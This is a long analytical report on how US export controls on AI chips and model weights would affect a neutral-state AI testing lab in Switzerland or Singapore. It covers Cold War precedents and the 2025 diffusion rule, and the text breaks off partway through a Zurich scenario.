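# Export controls and neutral states as hosts for frontier AI

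## What a neutral host for AI would need, and how US export law follows a chip abroad

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. States have long used them for arms and for goods with both civil and military uses, and since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The American rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States, and they also apply to most AI chips made elsewhere that never enter the country.

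That reach matters for proposals to build joint institutions for AI safety. The United States and China develop most of the leading models, and neither is likely to trust the other to inspect its models. A joint institution might therefore sit in a neutral host, meaning a state outside both rivals' alliances that houses a facility meant to serve both. Switzerland and Singapore are obvious candidates. A laboratory in Geneva or Singapore might want to test American and Chinese models side by side on its own machines. Whether it could do so if Washington or Beijing objected depends on what the laboratory holds, where its machines came from and who uses them.

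### Three things a host might hold

A secretariat that discusses models but never runs them needs offices, staff and ordinary computers, but no controlled hardware. Scientists from both sides could agree on a test there, compare results and keep records, and export law would rarely restrict this work. However, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods, software and technology with civil and military uses, treat the release of controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export, so an American engineer who explained the inner workings of a controlled chip at a Geneva meeting could need a licence.

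A neutral host starts to depend on others when it wants to run the models. An outside tester can send questions to the developer's servers over the internet, but the developer can watch the tests, change the model or cut off access. A host that wants independence from the developer needs a copy of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and a cluster of chips to run the model on.

The size of the cluster needed depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with published weights, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Two such servers, with sixteen chips in total, are enough to run the model and have it answer questions. A laboratory that wants to retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, or run thousands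 of copies as agents, needs far more. The most demanding work requires frontier compute, meaning a cluster large enough to train or fully test the most capable models of its day.

US officials have singled out the same two objects, chips and weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the EAR, explained why in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. Training an advanced model takes a large cluster of chips. The resulting weights are valuable because a competitor can often look up or reverse-engineer the rest of a model's design more easily than it can train new weights. BIS therefore proposed to require licenses for both worldwide.

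It never enforced that rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a new rule in November 2026 removed most of it, including the entry for model weights on the US control list. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR. An item without an entry normally falls into EAR99, a residual class that needs no licence for most destinations but is still subject to the controls on particular users and uses. The host would also need the consent of the company that owns the weights. Published weights are much easier to host, because the EAR generally do not cover published information. A laboratory in Geneva can copy R1 without US permission, and the Chinese government has no practical way to take the copy back.

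### Neutral in law, non-aligned by policy

Swiss neutrality is a legal status that the European powers recognised in 1815. The Hague Conventions of 1907 set out what neutrality requires in a war between other states. A neutral state must stay out of the fighting, and if it restricts private exports of arms and military supplies, it must restrict them equally for both sides. Any state that stays out of a war takes on these duties for that war, but Switzerland has committed to them in advance.

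Singapore has made no such commitment. It joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1970 and has no mutual defence treaty with the United States or China, but its government can change this policy, and an agreement with Washington has let US forces use Singaporean bases since 1990. The difference may matter little to an AI laboratory in peacetime but could matter a good deal in a war between the two powers. If the Swiss government itself then enforced a US licence condition that admitted American users to a cluster and shut out Chinese ones, this would be hard to reconcile with the duty of equal treatment.

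Neither status changes how the EAR treat a chip, because they have no category for neutral states. They sort countries into lettered groups, including Country Group D:5, which lists arms-embargoed countries such as China. BIS adds further requirements for countries from which it fears chips will be diverted to others. Under the rules of November 2026, these requirements apply to Singapore but not to Switzerland.

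### The makers of AI chips and the American measure of their power

Almost every advanced chip that a host could buy relies on American technology. Nvidia, an American firm, designs more of them than any other company, and AMD, Google and Amazon, also American, design most of the rest outside China. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these chips. It uses machines from ASML of the Netherlands and from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Two more American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, supply much of the chip-design software. Huawei and other Chinese firms design alternatives, but a host that relied on those would depend on Beijing instead.

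US law measures the power of such chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each is a multiplication followed by an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is in effect the chip's advertised speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest product counts.

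The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 (989 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high that rely on skipping zeros in the data, but the legal measure excludes them. The main US control on data-centre chips, entry 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

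An exporter calculates the aggregate TPP of larger equipment by adding the TPP of every chip in it, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. A server with eight H100s therefore has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. Analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, one for each 15,800 TPP. BIS used aggregate TPP for the country caps in the diffusion rule and for the November 2026 remote access threshold of 12,000,000, which equals about 760 H100s.

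### From a design in California to a rack in Zurich

A chip of this class can be designed in California and reach a laboratory in Zurich without ever entering the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, a contractor builds it into a server in Malaysia, and the laboratory installs the server.

The EAR cover technology as well as goods, so sending a controlled chip's design file from California to Taiwan is an export. It ordinarily needs no licence, because Taiwan is not among the destinations for which BIS requires one, but the transaction already falls under US law.

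In Taiwan the foreign direct product rule takes over. It brings foreign-made items under the EAR when they derive from US technology, software or equipment. In an earlier version of the text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* define a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. A chip can qualify in two ways:

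- Listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as certain design software, directly produced the chip.
- The chip comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of listed US technology or software, or from a plant with a "major component" that is.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, whether it was built in the United States or elsewhere. This second route makes the rule hard to escape. A chip designer could conceivably do without American design software, but a factory that makes advanced chips has hundreds of machines, and a single essential machine derived from the relevant American technology is enough to bring the factory's chips under the rule.

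The rule also has a destination test, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened in stages. The earlier text covered advanced chips only when the seller knew that they were bound for China or Macau. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the test to further countries of concern, and the diffusion rule then extended it to any location worldwide. The November 2026 rule discards most of the diffusion rule but keeps this worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster regard as a major development. Our chip is therefore subject to the EAR when it leaves the factory, even if every later buyer is Swiss. Whether a particular shipment of it needs a licence is a separate question.

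TSMC has a further duty, because foundries and chip-packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in April describes three ways to rebut the presumption, which depend on approved designers, approved packaging companies or designers who meet set criteria. The presumption guards against customers who pass off AI chips as less powerful ones, so it changes little for a chip that its Californian designer openly sells as an AI chip.

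The shipment to Malaysia is a reexport, meaning the movement of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, which BIS counts among five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion means chips going to a user or country other than the one licensed or declared. Companies with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips without that licence if the supplier files reports. A Taiwanese contractor cannot use this exemption, so it would have to apply for a licence or fit its work within an exception for chip manufacturing that the rule preserves.

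Export controls still apply to the chip once it is in a server. The 2023 rule added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine entries on the control list. These cover equipment that the list already controls for another reason, such as its encryption, and that also reaches the performance thresholds for AI chips. If the contractor then hands the finished server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which can also need a licence.

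The last leg, Malaysia to Zurich, is a second reexport. BIS does not currently require a licence for Switzerland as a destination, so a Swiss laboratory with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese customers can normally take delivery without one. But the server remains subject to the EAR for as long as it exists. Selling it to another institute in Zurich is an in-country transfer, and sending it on to Singapore is a reexport to a destination for which BIS now requires a licence. A change in how the laboratory uses the server can also trigger the new control on data centres, and according to Morrison Foerster this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale.

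Under the *de minimis* rule, some foreign-made goods fall outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up only a small share of their value, often a quarter or less. The new data centre control removes this exemption for a holder who knows that a machine will serve the prohibited use, however much of its hardware is foreign.

Swiss police do not enforce the EAR. Washington's power over the laboratory comes mostly from the laboratory's future need for replacement chips, software updates and next-generation servers. BIS can put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, which cuts it off from controlled American goods. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and new licence requirements. A laboratory that defied an American objection could probably keep its existing machines for some years, but AI clusters become outdated quickly and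 it would have trouble replacing them.

### Controls by destination, by use and by parent company

A shipment of advanced chips needs a licence if it fails any one of three tests. The destination test depends only on the country the chips are shipped to. If a university in Singapore orders two servers with sixteen chips in all, the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies, while the same order from a university in Zurich does not.

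Since 2023, the headquarters test has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state, wherever the company itself operates. The Zurich subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore needs a licence for the two servers that its neighbour can import freely. The test exists because a buyer can set up a subsidiary almost anywhere. In the diffusion rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries.

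An end-use test depends on what the chips will do and for whom. Until recently it left a large gap, because BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. This meant a Chinese developer could rent chips that it had no right to receive. The November 2026 rule narrows the gap by requiring a licence where a data centre will provide computing power above the threshold to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

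The third test is the difficult one for a neutral host. An institution founded by treaty and seated in Geneva has no parent company in Beijing, and Switzerland passes the destination test. But the institution is neutral because it serves both rivals, and if Chinese developers run large jobs on its cluster, it comes under the control.

Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its policy for granting licences without changing the requirement. The 2023 rule told officials to presume approval for most destinations and to presume denial for D:5 countries and for companies with a parent there. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Those chips still needed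 a licence, but the chance of getting one changed within days, by administrative decision. A host that plans a cluster to last five years has to allow for several such changes, in either direction.

### How much computing power neutral states have

The chips are concentrated, as is the power to license them. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of 500 systems and found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, so the shares are rough, but errors of a few points would not change the overall pattern.

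Their largest system, the Colossus cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips in March 2025. The Alps system at Switzerland's national supercomputing centre in Lugano has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 units, each with a processor of the same generation and speed as the H100. Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Singapore's national supercomputing centre has a much smaller AI system, ASPIRE 2A+, with 320 H100s. Commercial data centres in Singapore hold more chips, but an institution would have to rent them from the owners.

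| System | AI chips | Approximate aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis (March 2025) | 200,000 | 3.2 billion |
| Alps, Lugano | 10,752 | 170 million |
| ASPIRE 2A+, Singapore | 320 | 5 million |

At equal efficiency, a training run that took Colossus three months would take all of Alps more than four and a half years. This understates the gap between Alps and the frontier, because Colossus as it was in early 2025 is no longer the frontier. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled about every nine months. If that pace has held, the largest cluster at the end of 2026 has the computing power of about a million H100s, nearly a hundred times that of Alps.

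Testing models takes less computing power than training them, and a machine like Alps could test many models thoroughly. But to train frontier models on a machine that matched even Colossus as it stood in March 2025, Switzerland would have to import roughly 190,000 more H100-class chips, all of which would be subject to the EAR if they came from the usual suppliers.

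## Computers in neutral states under earlier controls, 1951 to 2012

Neutral states depended on American technology and export law decades before AI chips existed. The United States introduced strict controls on trade with communist countries in 1948. In the winter of 1949–50, it and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee, known as CoCom, in Paris to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members at first kept it secret.

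Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom, saying that membership would be incompatible with their neutrality. But the embargo could hardly work without them. Both had stayed out of the Second World War and could make many of the goods that CoCom members no longer sold to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's European members were unwilling to ban goods that the bloc could buy elsewhere.

### The Swiss bargain of 1951

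*No room for neutrality* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) recounts that Switzerland first offered its own limits. It introduced controls on imports and re-exports and held its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc at a "normal level" (*courant normal*), the level of 1949–50. Swiss firms would not profit from orders that CoCom members had turned down. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss attempts to buy essential American goods.

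In July 1951 a US delegation led by Harold Linder, a State Department official, came to Bern. *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (Patterson, 1951), a telegram from the American minister there, relayed Linder's account of the opening Swiss offer. The Swiss proposed yearly quotas of about $5 million for new orders of the most sensitive goods, and also wanted to honour existing contracts, worth about $6 million for 1951. Linder calculated that exports could reach nearly twice the "normal" level, which was itself well above the roughly $3 million of 1947–48.

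Linder wanted an embargo with no quota. The Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible" and that neutrality required normal trade. When one of them asked about Swiss applications for American export licences, Linder said he could not recommend approving them under the circumstances. According to Patterson, the American delegation left convinced that its firmness had shaken the Swiss. SWI swissinfo.ch (2024) reports that the United States also threatened economic sanctions.

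On 23 July Linder and Jean Hotz, the head of the Swiss trade office, reached an oral "gentlemen's agreement". Switzerland promised to cut its exports of many strategic goods further, to an "essential" level. The United States accepted limits somewhat looser than CoCom's and did not insist that Switzerland join. Switzerland kept its access to American supplies.

The Swiss government could call its export controls neutral because no written commitment tied it to CoCom. It approved the agreement on 27 July and kept it secret so that its policy of strict neutrality would remain credible (Kästli 2003). Officials described the controls as "autonomous" and later argued that neutrality applied only to political and military matters. This argument was fairly strong legally, since international law did not restrict a neutral's trade and the Cold War was not formally a war. But Switzerland had limited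 its trade with one side at the request of the other, and the secrecy suggests that the government knew this would not look neutral.

The economic cost to Switzerland was small, although machine exports suffered. Trade with the bloc made up about 6% of Swiss trade, according to a 1951 paper for the US National Security Council that the State Department later published, and Bern valued that trade mainly as a sign of impartiality. The government ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its embargo, but continued to restrict exports.

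Sweden reached a similar unofficial understanding in June 1951. Because Sweden stayed outside CoCom, its firms had to keep proving that Washington could trust them, and they sometimes applied the embargo more strictly than CoCom members did. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. Denmark, as a member, could join other small states in blocking American proposals, while Sweden and Switzerland each negotiated with Washington on its own. Jensen-Eriksen thinks the neutrals would have done better to bargain as a bloc.

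### Member's treatment without membership

By the 1980s, American officials were particularly worried about computers. In November 1983, customs officers in Hamburg and in Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer system that a dealer had routed through South Africa towards the Soviet Union. Western governments feared that goods could easily get around the embargo through neutral ports and trading companies.

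Congress responded partly with incentives. Its 1985 amendments to the Export Administration Act, the law behind the EAR at the time, gave CoCom members quicker access to American technology. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* sets out the terms. The Commerce Department had to decide most individual applications for exports to members within 15 working days, or 30 if it gave notice. If it missed the deadline, the export counted as licensed. Less sensitive goods could go to members without an individual application. Section 5(k) of the Act offered the same treatment to countries outside CoCom that agreed to impose comparable controls.

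The European neutrals benefited from this approach. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland had arrangements with Washington by 1987, and the United States counted all three, along with Finland but not Singapore, as cooperating with CoCom before it dissolved in 1994. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* reports that people the panel met in Europe in 1986 often said Switzerland, Austria and Sweden had recently adopted CoCom-like procedures and were now less of a problem than Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea or Taiwan. Diversion remained a sensitive subject in Sweden and Austria, where officials were trying to detect it but had limited legal power to stop goods in transit.

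Another provision of the Act provided for removing nearly all controls on exports to countries whose systems the President certified. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) notes that no country had yet been certified.

The CIA's *Switzerland* (1987), a secret evaluation of Swiss export law that has since become public, documents Swiss practice in unusual detail. A Swiss company that wanted a controlled American computer obtained an import certificate, known as a "Swiss Blue", and sent it to its supplier for the US licence application. In doing so, the company promised not to re-export the machine without permission from the Swiss authorities, who gave it only if the country of origin agreed. From January 1986, shippers also had to show that controlled goods passing through Switzerland were going somewhere the country of origin allowed. The Swiss took their list of controlled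 goods directly from CoCom's, but the Swiss ordinance never mentioned CoCom.

Bern held firm on some points. It let Swiss firms sell their own technology to the bloc up to a yearly value, a limit the CIA traced to the gentlemen's agreement of 1951. If the CIA was right, part of that agreement stayed in effect for more than thirty years after it formally ended. A product could count as Swiss if controlled foreign parts made up no more than 10 to 15% of its value. The Swiss also refused to consult American officials about particularly sensitive exports, because they thought this would amount to CoCom membership.

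American officials could not inspect a computer in Switzerland themselves. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code prohibits official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so Swiss officials carried out checks at American request. Austria let US officials make their own checks if they gave notice. Article 271 is still in force, so if the United States made inspections a condition for exporting AI chips to a laboratory in Zurich, the Swiss government would have to authorise them or send its own inspectors.

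### Sorting countries by computing speed

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, put it into effect in January 1996. The system rated each computer by its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP today, this figure was calculated from the hardware rather than measured on real work.

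The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) placed Switzerland in Tier 1, along with Austria, Finland, Sweden and most of Western Europe. These countries could receive computers of any speed without an individual licence. Singapore was in Tier 2, which required an individual licence above 10,000 MTOPS, although the bureau said it would generally approve applications. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. Sales to civilian buyers there required a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and sales to military buyers required one above 2,000. Tier 4 was for states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea.

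The bureau had chosen 7,000 MTOPS because it expected computers up to that level to become widely available around the world within two years, which would make a ban on them pointless. It had chosen 10,000 MTOPS because it saw a significant number of strategic uses for computers at or above that level, but no fixed number could keep the two groups of computers apart for long.

| Date | Tier 2 limit (Singapore), MTOPS | Upper Tier 3 limit (China), MTOPS |
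|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Until August 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| From August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| From January 2001 | Tier 2 abolished | 85,000 |

Ordinary processors improved too quickly for the regulations to keep up. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the official definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500, and two years later the bureau dropped the term. Manufacturers were building workstations with several fast microprocessors, and better software let users split hard problems across networks of machines. A buyer could therefore assemble a powerful system from parts that each fell below the limit. The bureau barred exporters from using the general licences if they knew of such a plan, but it could do little about machines that anyone could buy. It had planned to review the limits every 18 to 24 months, but from July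 1999 the government moved to reviews every six months, a change the Federal Register (2000) attributes to rapid advances in microprocessors.

Singapore's separate limit lasted only five years. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, so Singapore could import the same computers as Switzerland. Singapore still did not get equal treatment under the rules on software for developing or producing the fastest computers. Those rules included a list of countries, published in the Federal Register in March 2002, that named Switzerland but not Singapore.

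The 1996 rule also barred nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using computers above 2,000 MTOPS exported under the new general licence, whether in person or "computationally". This applied even in Tier 1, so a research institute in Geneva could not give an Iranian physicist an account on such a machine without separate permission. Commercial owners only had to prevent such users from programming the machine. American rules therefore covered remote users long before the November 2026 rule, but only as a condition on particular machines and for a few nationalities.

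The rule's other feature was an exemption for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which could receive computers of any speed without an individual export licence. The exemption did not cover machines above 7,000 MTOPS going to countries in Tiers 3 and 4, so the agency could equip its headquarters in neutral Austria more freely than its work in China or Iran. US law still contains a few exemptions for international bodies.

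### WIPO's computers in Iran and North Korea

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is a UN agency in Geneva that administers patent and trademark treaties. For some years it supplied computers to patent offices in developing countries. In 2012 it became public that some had gone to Iran and North Korea, both under UN sanctions, and that the shipments included technology of American origin.

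WIPO said that the computers were "standard IT equipment" and that its member states' laws did not bind it. Many lawyers would accept that a UN agency has immunity from national courts. But that immunity belongs to the agency and does not change the status of the goods. A company that knowingly supplies American computers for shipment to Iran can still break US law, even if its customer is a UN agency.

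WIPO retreated in practice after a couple of months. IPWatchdog's *WIPO Responds on Sending Computers to North Korea, Iran* (2012) lists the measures WIPO announced in July. Its lawyers would consult the relevant UN sanctions committee where necessary, and each year WIPO would submit its plans for any sanctioned country in advance. It referred the past shipments to the committees and promised an external review. It also stopped providing computer hardware to any country.

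In September the UN committees cleared both sets of shipments, although they thought WIPO should have consulted them first. This did not settle the matter in Washington. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Clears WIPO Shipments To Iran* (2012) pointed out that US sanctions might be tougher than the UN's.

The external reviewers, Stig Edqvist and John Barker, were much harsher. Edqvist was a Swedish police official, and Barker was an American lawyer and former State Department official who specialised in export controls. WIPO gave them three weeks and fairly narrow terms of reference, but they produced a 77-page report. Fox News took the headline *U.N. shipment of high tech to North Korea, Iran unjustified and unfathomable* from their verdict. The UN committees had considered whether WIPO broke UN sanctions, while the reviewers also judged whether sending the equipment was defensible.

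The House Foreign Affairs Committee had opened an investigation in July. In a statement that The New American reproduced, its senior Republican and Democrat, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Howard Berman, demanded an independent inquiry into how WIPO could have sent "sophisticated U.S.-origin technology" to Iran and North Korea. After the external report appeared, the US government called for monthly, quarterly and annual reviews of WIPO's assistance to sanctioned states, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued*. In September 2013 members of Congress urged the administration to oppose the re-election of WIPO's director general, Francis Gurry, but he won a second term in 2014.

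### Reselling a machine and sharing it

Neutrality did not protect Switzerland from American pressure in these episodes, nor did international status protect WIPO. Switzerland depended on goods it had not yet received, and WIPO needed the support of its most powerful member. Both gave way in substance but not in form. Switzerland stayed out of CoCom but took its control list from the committee, and WIPO denied any wrongdoing but stopped sending computers to anyone. Switzerland got something in return, partly because its machine makers could have undermined the embargo. A neutral state that makes no advanced AI chips has less to bargain with.

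Waiting for the limits to rise worked for Singapore in the 1990s because many companies were making faster computers and Washington saw little point in controlling what anyone could buy. It would help a frontier AI laboratory less than it helped an ordinary computer buyer in 1996, because by the time an older chip is released from control, the laboratory's rivals are buying newer ones. Country categories also do not always become more generous. The diffusion rule of January 2025 put Switzerland in the same middle tier as Singapore.

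The more serious difference is that a neutral state's promise to keep a computer within its borders now offers much less protection. Switzerland gave Washington this assurance through the Swiss Blue, and for most of the Cold War it was enough, because a Soviet engineer could not easily use a machine in Zurich from Moscow. Developers can now rent chips over a network, and a joint laboratory could not promise to shut out one side's users.

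## The January 2025 diffusion rule and its middle tier

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and to certain blacklisted companies. It feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to further countries of concern and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The controls did not limit the number of chips going elsewhere, so a buyer in Zurich or Singapore with no Chinese parent could import enough to train a frontier model without a US licence. In January 2025 BIS explained that it had so far dealt with small quantities going to dangerous places, and now wanted to restrict large quantities going anywhere else.

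The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule is still the most detailed statement of how much computing power Washington was prepared to let a neutral state have, and on what terms.

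### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to any country, with some exceptions. The most generous exception was for 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The other six were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could receive any number of chips without a licence once they signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based elsewhere, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

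For the top tier, BIS chose 18 countries that had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests, but it did not publish an assessment of each country. The Diplomat (2025) described the 18 as allies that had aligned their China policy with Washington's, above all on export controls. That description fits Japan and the Netherlands, which had restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines, but it fits Ireland poorly, since Ireland is militarily neutral and outside NATO. Neutrality alone did not decide a country's tier, because the middle tier included NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and Greece as well as neutral Austria and Switzerland.

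At the other end, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed states of Country Group D:5. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 of these states, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but also Cambodia, Haiti and Lebanon. The paragraph containing this policy stayed in the regulations after BIS decided not to enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later amended that paragraph to allow case-by-case review for China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200.

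All other countries formed the middle tier, including Switzerland, Singapore, India, Israel and Brazil. The restrictions depended on where an organisation was headquartered as well as where its machines were. A Swiss institute could not avoid them by putting its machines in Munich, because the exception for Germany did not cover organisations headquartered outside the favoured countries.

### How a middle-tier facility could get chips

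A facility in the middle tier could get chips through four routes. It could own the chips itself under the first three, but only companies from the United States and the 18 partners could use the fourth.

| Route | Limit | H100-equivalents | What the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | 1,700 | Each buyer, including its parent |
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in a country together |
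| Country allocation with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 | The same |
| National validated end user | 5.06 billion TPP by 2027 | 320,000 | Each approved company in each country |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total in one country | Varies | Each approved company |

Small orders needed no licence under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. The buyer had to certify that it was within the annual limit and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days, and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (total processing performance), about 200 H100s. Buyers could not use distributors. The White House expected this exception to cover most orders from universities and research institutions, according to TechRepublic's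 *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*.

Larger orders needed an ordinary licence and counted towards the country allocation. The allocation was the same for every middle-tier country, so Switzerland could have as many chips as India. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its limit, then refuse further applications. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, which made it difficult to reserve part of the allocation for a later project. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, so Switzerland's Alps system would not have used any of the Swiss allocation. A government could have its allocation raised by up to 100% by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The list of countries that had done so was empty when the rule came out.

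An operator could get its own allowance by becoming a national validated end user, a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance to run data centres in a particular country. The allowance started at 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and rose to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. These were limits on the total installed, and several companies could each have an allowance in the same country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for approved companies did not count towards the country allocation.

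BIS set this allowance to stay about 12 months behind the cluster it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. It may have underestimated how fast clusters would grow. If the largest cluster at the end of 2026 has the computing power of about a million H100s, as the trend found by Pilz and colleagues suggests, a company at the limit would be about 17 months behind.

A universal validated end user needed only one approval to build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group. It could put at most 7% of its total AI computing power in any single middle-tier country and 25% across the whole tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The White House (2025) expected the 7% to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, and said the arrangement would strengthen American leadership while "keeping frontier training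 at home".

### What a validated end user had to promise

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet a long list of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as a supplement to its regulations. The main ones were:

- The company had to be free of ownership, control or influence from embargoed countries, and of ties to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules cover. Joint research counted as a tie.
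- It had to report loans and investments from embargoed countries, apart from small holdings in some listed companies, and any joint ventures with organisations there.
- It could not depend on advanced chips or network equipment from companies based in those countries, which excluded Huawei.
- People who had worked for an embargoed country's government, military or intelligence services could not enter the data centre unescorted. Former employees of companies from those countries needed extra vetting.
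- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard that US agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The company had to report the number, type and location of its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of its records and facilities. It had 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering during shipment.

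Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could show that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the machines responded to signals from secure servers nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the machine is close.

The conditions also limited what approved companies could do with their chips. Without further permission, they could not train closed models using 10²⁶ or more operations in a middle-tier data centre. They also needed permission to store the weights of such models there, unless a company from a favoured country owned or ran the site. They could fine-tune such a model using up to 25% of its original training operations. They could also run models for customers and rent out chips for that purpose.

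An End-User Review Committee of US agencies made the decision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the committee considers an applicant's record, its foreign business relationships and the host country's export controls, and wants the applicant to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Such visits in Switzerland would have required the Swiss government's permission under Article 271 of the Criminal Code. The supplement also made national status depend on an arrangement between the two governments, though the main text of the rule provided only that BIS might seek assurances. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

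### A testing centre near Zurich

Suppose an international testing centre near Zurich, with Swiss headquarters and no parent company, had wanted to own a cluster and examine American and Chinese models on it. How much permission it needed from the US government would have depended mostly on the size of the cluster.

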